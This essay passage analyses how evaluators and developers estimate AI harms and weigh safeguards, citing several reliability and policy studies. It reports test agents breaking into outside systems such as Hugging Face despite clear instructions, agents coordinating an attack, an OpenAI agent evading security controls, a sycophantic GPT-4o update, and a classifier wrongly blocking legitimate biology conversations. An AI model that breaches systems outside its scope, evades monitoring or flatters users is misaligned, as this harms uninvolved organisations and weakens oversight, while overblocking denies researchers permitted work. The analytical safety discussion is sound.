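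A more useful rate would be the share of agents that go ahead once they can reach a real system. Anthropic's six runs cannot provide it because Anthropic was looking for break-ins, so a run in which a model noticed the open connection and left it alone would not be among them. Only one of the six ended with the model stopping because the target was real.

About 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack, but they were reading each other's messages, sharing discoveries and handing out assignments, so statistically this is closer to one event than to 700. If the agent that started the main message board had failed to find a way to post, the attack might have been smaller or might not have happened. A developer that reran the test could see a very different number of agents join.

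Rates from these tests would also be a poor guide to ordinary use because the developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, and METR thinks OpenAI's would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. But customers routinely give agents access to real files, accounts and servers, so even a much lower rate per task could produce many incidents.

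Developers could better estimate how often agents overstep their instructions by publishing how many tasks their agents carried out, how many of those involved a restriction, and how often the agent got around it. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep records of internal use that could supply these numbers. As with chat logs, the accuracy of the rate would depend on the grader that labelled the cases.

### When a test causes the harm

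In these cases the tests themselves caused harm, although evaluators normally think of tests as a way to find out about harm before it happens. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that the victims can include organisations that did not train, test or host the model. Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's report had not agreed to take part in any test, and the first two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

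Part of the danger comes from the same conditions that make a test informative. Evaluators often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, and they give an agent a goal without prescribing a method. An agent that fails at first can try another tool, look somewhere else or ask another agent for help, whereas ordinary software keeps failing until a programmer changes it. Lu describes this as turning the test into an optimisation process, in which finding a way out of the test environment may help the agent pass.

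Stopping the agent may come too late. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its long-running model had published, but other competitors had already seen them, and several later record-breaking entries built on them. That did little damage, but stolen credentials or private data would be just as hard to take back. An agent may also have left programs running or passed work to other agents, so Lu recommends that a separate system check that everything has stopped.

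Lu's main recommendation is to put the essential barriers outside the part of the environment under test. Evaluators can then relax the inner safeguards and watch what an agent does without giving it a path to anyone else's computers. The outer barriers can be fairly simple. A rule that blocks all traffic to the public internet works even if nobody understands the agent's plan, provided someone has checked that the rule is in force.

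Isolating a test environment from the internet makes it less realistic, and models may recognise it as a test more easily. Evaluators sometimes compensate with realistic company names and documents, which become dangerous if the isolation fails. Anthropic's models had less reason to be careful with a real company because they had been told that everything around them was simulated.

Anthropic thinks that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented its incidents. Clear instructions would also make such tests easier to interpret, because an agent that violated them could not have misunderstood the exercise. But evaluators cannot rely on instructions to contain an agent, since the ExploitGym agents had clear instructions about the permitted method and recognised that Hugging Face was off limits.

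## Can predictions of harm support engineering design choices?

Even a rough prediction of harm can support a design choice if every plausible estimate of the harm leads to the same choice. Predictions about common misbehaviour are often accurate enough for this, but those about rare catastrophes seldom are, so designers have to justify safeguards against catastrophes in other ways.

### The break-even point

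A designer who is considering a safeguard needs to know how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much of it the safeguard would prevent. The designer can then compare the expected saving with the cost, and adopt the safeguard if

p × L × s > C

where p is the probability of the harm in a given year, L is the loss if it happens, s is the share of the expected loss that the safeguard prevents, and C is the safeguard's yearly cost.

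Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent might destroy a company's records, at a loss of $200 million, and that a safeguard costing $1 million a year would halve the chance. The safeguard breaks even when

p = C / (L × s) = 1 / (200 × 0.5) = 1%

| Engineers' estimate of the yearly risk | Average saving per year | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 20% | $2 million to $20 million | Adopt |
| 0.1% to 10% | $100,000 to $10 million | Not settled |
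| 0.8% to 1.2% | $800,000 to $1.2 million | Not settled, but little at stake |
| 0.01% to 0.5% | $10,000 to $500,000 | Reject |

The third estimate is by far the most precise, but its range includes the break-even point, so it doesn't show which choice is better. Choosing wrongly in that case would cost at most $200,000 a year.

Engineers can go further if they can estimate how likely each value of the risk is. Suppose the true risk is either 0.1% or 10%. The safeguard is then worth buying if the higher figure has more than about a 9% chance of being right, because the losses it would prevent in that case are much larger than its cost. At even odds, a test that revealed the true figure would be worth up to $450,000 a year, the average amount the company would save by not paying for a safeguard it didn't need.

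An error in s matters just as much as an error in p. People did misuse GPT-3, for example, but OpenAI's cap on output length did little to prevent it. The value of s also depends on which safeguards are already in place. If the risk in the example is 2%, the first safeguard saves $2 million a year. A second one that halved the remaining risk would save only $1 million a year, which equals its cost.

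OpenAI's deployment simulations forecast how often a model will misbehave, not financial losses, but the same reasoning applies to their errors. If estimates of the risk in the example were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the choice would be in doubt only for estimates between about 0.7% and 1.5%. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of about 21, and an error that large could reverse the choice for an estimate as low as 0.05%. OpenAI accepts that such errors make the simulations less trustworthy for deployment decisions, because a large predicted increase in some misbehaviour might be an artefact of the simulation.

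### Testing for very rare failures

For some systems, the acceptable probability of failure is too low for any practical test to measure. A commonly quoted requirement for computers in passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that this is not excessive, because across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They conclude that nobody could show in advance that complex software met such a standard.

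Their argument starts with the best possible test result, in which a program runs for t₀ hours and never fails. If failures occur at a constant average rate and the tester knows nothing else about the program, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore gives even odds of another thousand, and a 10% chance of another nine thousand. To get even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the tester would have to run the program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The rule of three leads to much the same difficulty.

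A tester who already has good reason to trust the program can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from that earlier trust. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a tester who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the program has those odds before testing begins.

A developer's record is one possible source of such a belief. If the same methods have produced n products, all successful, and nobody knew anything about those methods beforehand, the chance that the next product will succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%. That figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and software engineers have no agreed measure of similarity. The same problem arises with a language model that can do things its predecessors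 could not.

Fixing each fault as it appears helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system repaired this way. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose about twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

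A repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time. This is a problem for developers of language models, who often respond to a failure by training the model further. Training can change the model's behaviour on requests unrelated to the failure, and much of the earlier testing may then no longer apply.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic message still held eighteen years later. Faster computers could simulate far more hours of operation, but once a test is long enough, the main doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that judges the results is correct. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 had the same problem, with most of the largest errors coming from the replay software.

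According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Reliability requirements have nevertheless become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini note that the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor must fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than that for a reactor 20 years earlier.

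Littlewood and Strigini hold that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do. They set no fixed limit, although other writers often credit them with one. When a requirement exceeds what testing can establish, they see three honest options: use the system with limited confidence, don't use it, or accept a weaker requirement. Accepting a weaker requirement is a political decision about acceptable risk, and they would rather people made it openly than overstated the technical evidence to avoid it.

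A weaker requirement can be reasonable. For example, human surgeons make a fair number of mistakes, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients. Many predicted harms from chatbots are also common enough to measure.

### Probabilities without a record

Testing for rare failures produces some data, but there may be no data on harms without precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

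They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only a few ways. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Another is to calculate from a reliable model of how the event would happen. Astronomers combine the two to estimate the risk from asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones. There are no similar past events and no such model for extinction caused by AI, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

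A forecaster's record on other questions would not show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would give a one-in-a-million event a probability 10,000 times too high. Yet with a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

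Narayanan and Kapoor direct this objection at public policy and accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, whereas a company can risk its own money on a hunch. The developer of a widely used model is somewhere in between, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm never agreed to the risk.

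Very large losses also make the decision rule hard to use. The biosecurity panel that forecast the laboratory trial also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. If the loss were $1 trillion, one of the thresholds in the question, a safeguard that halved this risk would be worth between $25 million and $5 billion a year. If the safeguard cost $10 million, it would be worth buying at every estimate in that range, even though the highest is 200 times the lowest.

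However, no single company's safeguard would prevent half of all such outbreaks, since an attacker could use another model or no model at all. If it prevented 1% of the risk, it would be worth between $500,000 and $100 million, and the forecasts would no longer be enough to decide whether to spend $10 million on it. The designer would need a good estimate of the share of the risk that the safeguard prevents, which is even harder to estimate than the risk itself.

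Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of calculation to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. If the loss is large enough, the calculation justifies almost any precaution against almost any imaginable harm. It can also justify the opposite precaution, if somebody imagines that the first one might cause a catastrophe.

### Barriers that don't need a precise rate

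Engineers often install a safeguard without knowing how frequently anyone will need it. In a hazard analysis, they list the ways a system could cause harm, trace the events that would have to happen first, and look for a place to interrupt them. For the agent with access to a company's records, the chain might start with a misunderstood instruction, continue with a command to delete a table, and end with the loss of the only copy. Requiring a person to approve deletions would interrupt the chain before the table is deleted, and a nightly backup would leave another copy if the deletion went ahead.

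Suppose the backup costs $10,000 a year and prevents 95% of the $200 million loss. It breaks even if the yearly risk of that loss is about 0.005%, or 1 in 19,000. People who disagree about whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% can therefore agree on the backup. Their decision still depends on a probability, but they only need to be confident that it isn't extremely small.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for this agent might claim that it cannot cause a permanent loss of records. Two narrower claims would support this: the agent has no access to the backups, and staff can restore the records from them. An engineer could support the first by checking the agent's permissions and the second by rehearsing a restoration, without knowing how often the agent issues a bad command.

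Littlewood and Strigini report that some safety specialists they respect reject all failure rates for software as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion, and would rather insist on better engineering practices. Littlewood and Strigini reply that calling one set of practices better than another is itself a claim about how often accidents will happen. They also complain that the industry has collected little evidence on how well its recommended practices work. For example, nobody counts how often a property that engineers have "proved" about a program turns out to be false.

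Safety cases for AI models usually depend on claims that are much harder to check than an agent's permissions. Barnett and Thiergart identify two common ones. The first is that a model that doesn't show a dangerous capability in evaluations probably can't cause harm with it. This is doubtful because testers may have failed to elicit the capability. The second is that weaker "precursor" capabilities will appear first and give the developer time to act. But the dangerous capability may arrive before the next round of tests, or at the same time as its precursor, and the developer would then get no warning even if every evaluation went as planned.

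Adding barriers helps, though often by less than it seems to. Suppose a developer puts two filters on a chatbot and each misses 5% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 dangerous request in 400 gets past both, but if they miss the same requests, 1 in 20 does and the second filter is useless. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail at different times. Reliability improved, but by much less than independent failures would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A developer therefore needs to test two filters together to find out how well they perform together.

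The more serious weakness is that a hazard analysis covers only hazards somebody has thought of. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face together were supposed to work separately. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a model trained partly on genetic data might notice biological threats that no human expert has considered, in which case no expert would know to test for them.

Unlike filters for particular topics, general barriers give some protection against hazards that nobody listed. A backup restores the records whether an agent, an employee or a fire destroyed them, and cutting off internet access is just as general. But general barriers tend to block useful work. An agent without internet access can't book a flight, for example. Developers usually remove these barriers when they turn an experiment into a product.

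### Acting before anyone has observed the harm

A developer can add a backup without persuading anyone else that it is necessary, but a government has to decide how much evidence it needs before imposing safeguards on a whole industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent anyone from gathering it.

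Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because such rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include requiring developers to register their most advanced systems, commission outside risk assessments, monitor use after release and report serious incidents.

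They argue in part that the existing evidence is biased because companies decide what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents may turn up in court. Without a legal duty to keep records, a careful company that writes down its worries may be worse off than a careless one that doesn't.

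Casper and colleagues also warn against being reassured by a record without failures. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. By the formula for past successes, someone who knew only about those nine missions should have expected about a 9% chance of failure on the tenth, and the engineers had other information that suggested the danger was greater.

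One article that Casper and colleagues criticize is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani and 16 co-authors. It argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". It also calls for research on how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology, and for a blueprint that matches policy responses to different conditions in society. Casper and colleagues find these goals easy to agree with but too vague to act on.

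The two sides are closer than this criticism suggests. Both would demand more evidence for costly restrictions, and both want more research on the risks. They differ mainly over whether governments should already compel companies to produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues have the better argument on this point, because companies hold most of the relevant records and have little reason to volunteer damaging ones. Their claim that extra paperwork is a negligible cost is less convincing for small developers, though they propose applying most of the requirements only to the most advanced systems.

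Deciding in advance how to respond to possible evidence can also make agreement easier. People who disagree about whether novices will ever make a virus with a chatbot's help might still agree on what to do if a laboratory trial showed that a quarter of them could. However, such an agreement needs someone to run the trial regularly, and it does not protect against a harm that occurs without a warning result.

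Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm whatever its source. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them were wrong. Examples are early-warning systems, legal protection for outside researchers and help for software companies in finding their own security flaws. For biology, their later essay for the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) recommends better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking of dangerous materials.

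These measures avoid much of the trouble with the decision rule. If screening DNA orders prevents enough ordinary bioterrorism to justify its cost, a government can adopt it without estimating the extra risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out restrictions on AI companies, but they want stronger justification for a restriction that is meant to prevent a harm nobody has demonstrated, burdens companies that would not themselves commit the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

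Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government has a poor record of investing in resilience. They also recall that before defences against internet attacks improved, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. A society can recover from such disruption, but resilience cannot undo the deaths caused by an epidemic.

They also apply their scepticism about forecasts unevenly. The essay on extinction probabilities predicts that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. They give arguments for this, such as the danger of relying on a few companies with the same weaknesses, but the prediction has no better record than the ones they reject. If the risk can't be estimated, they can't be confident about which policies increase it.

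### An update that users liked

Developers cannot use any of these positions to decide whether to release a particular version of a model. OpenAI faced that choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the company released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too flattering and agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy.

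Most of the evidence had favoured release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, its offline evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked it.

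OpenAI went ahead because of users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described the company's biggest mistake as trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

The A/B tests may have been sound as experiments, but their construct validity was weak because they measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. A more sycophantic model could therefore do better on such a test because of the flattery that made it worse. A larger test would have measured users' preferences more precisely without fixing this problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI admitted to putting too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

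Later evidence supported the testers, but how much weight their doubts deserved at the time is less clear. Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying the release to investigate would have cost $1 million, that a bad release would do $20 million of damage, and that an investigation would catch half of all bad releases. The delay would have been worthwhile if the testers' unease meant at least a 10% chance of a bad release. That chance depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and those cases go unreported. OpenAI could find out by recording its testers' doubts before each release and comparing them with the outcomes.

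OpenAI could also reverse this decision, which made it less risky than many others. The company runs ChatGPT on its own computers, so it could restore the old version within three days. That is still a long time for a product with hundreds of millions of users, some of them in a mental health crisis, and nobody has measured how much harm the update did. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it, so it should demand stronger evidence before release.

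### Safeguards against biological misuse

A month later, Anthropic made a more cautious choice with Claude Opus 4. According to *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic's policy requires stricter safeguards if a model reaches a threshold for dangerous capabilities, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons, so the policy required the stricter safeguards.

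Anthropic had trained its earlier models to refuse dangerous requests and had protected them against opportunistic theft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company started work on a stricter standard while its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still did not require it. The stricter standard is meant to withstand sophisticated attackers other than governments. Starting early mattered because a developer that begins building safeguards only after a worrying test result has to choose between delaying the release and releasing the model without them.

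Anthropic based its choice largely on its trial on written plans. Later evidence has not shown whether the choice was right. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models was too small to settle the question, and newer models seem to give better advice. Even a clear finding that Opus 4 was harmless would not make the precaution unreasonable, because it can be reasonable to guard against a harm that never occurs.

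Under such a policy, a precautionary safeguard could become permanent, because developers can seldom rule out a dangerous ability. That may be acceptable if the safeguard is effective and imposes little burden. Several other developers strengthened their safeguards on similar grounds in 2025, and all of them need to know what those safeguards prevent and what burdens they impose.

Those two questions call for different kinds of evidence. Consider a classifier that blocks dangerous questions about biology. The developer can learn little about its benefit from ordinary use, because real attackers are rare and hard to identify, so it has to hire people to attack the classifier. Suppose that these testers get a dangerous answer in 80% of attempts without the classifier and 5% with it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The classifier then stops about 94% of the attempts that would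 otherwise succeed.

That figure overstates the protection if attackers can keep trying. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. But an attacker would probably need many correct answers to make a weapon, and the developer might notice and close the account first. The testers should therefore attempt a whole project instead of single questions, under the same monitoring that a real attacker would face.

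Adversarial tests don't show how often the classifier blocks legitimate conversations either, because the people who run them are not asking ordinary questions. The developer needs real traffic to measure this. A low overall error rate can hide a high rate in one subject. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ten million conversations a day, or 40,000. If only 1% of conversations concern biology and all the mistakes fall among them, the classifier wrongly blocks 40% of conversations about biology. Almost all the people affected would be students, doctors and researchers, some of whom might be working on vaccines.

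A developer can refuse fewer legitimate requests without giving up much protection, for instance by letting verified researchers use a less restricted version. The developer would then apply the decision rule to each group separately. A strict classifier may prevent a good deal of harm per refusal when applied to anonymous users, but it would prevent very little when applied to a known laboratory that already has the expertise and the pathogens.

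### Restoring access after a failure

OpenAI had better evidence than a forecast when it paused its long-running agent in 2026. During internal use, the company had seen the agent evade security controls in ways its tests had missed.

Deciding when to restore access was harder. OpenAI added safeguards, restored limited access, and saw no serious evasion for some weeks. If that period was four weeks and nothing else were known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the agent an even chance of going another four weeks without a serious evasion and about a 7% chance of going a year.

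OpenAI had better grounds for restoring access than a few weeks without an incident. It had designed the safeguards to stop the failures it had seen, and it was watching the agent more closely, so it had a better chance of stopping a new evasion before it did much damage. Both grounds depend on the monitoring working as intended, which OpenAI could check by having testers stage evasions and counting how many the monitoring catches.
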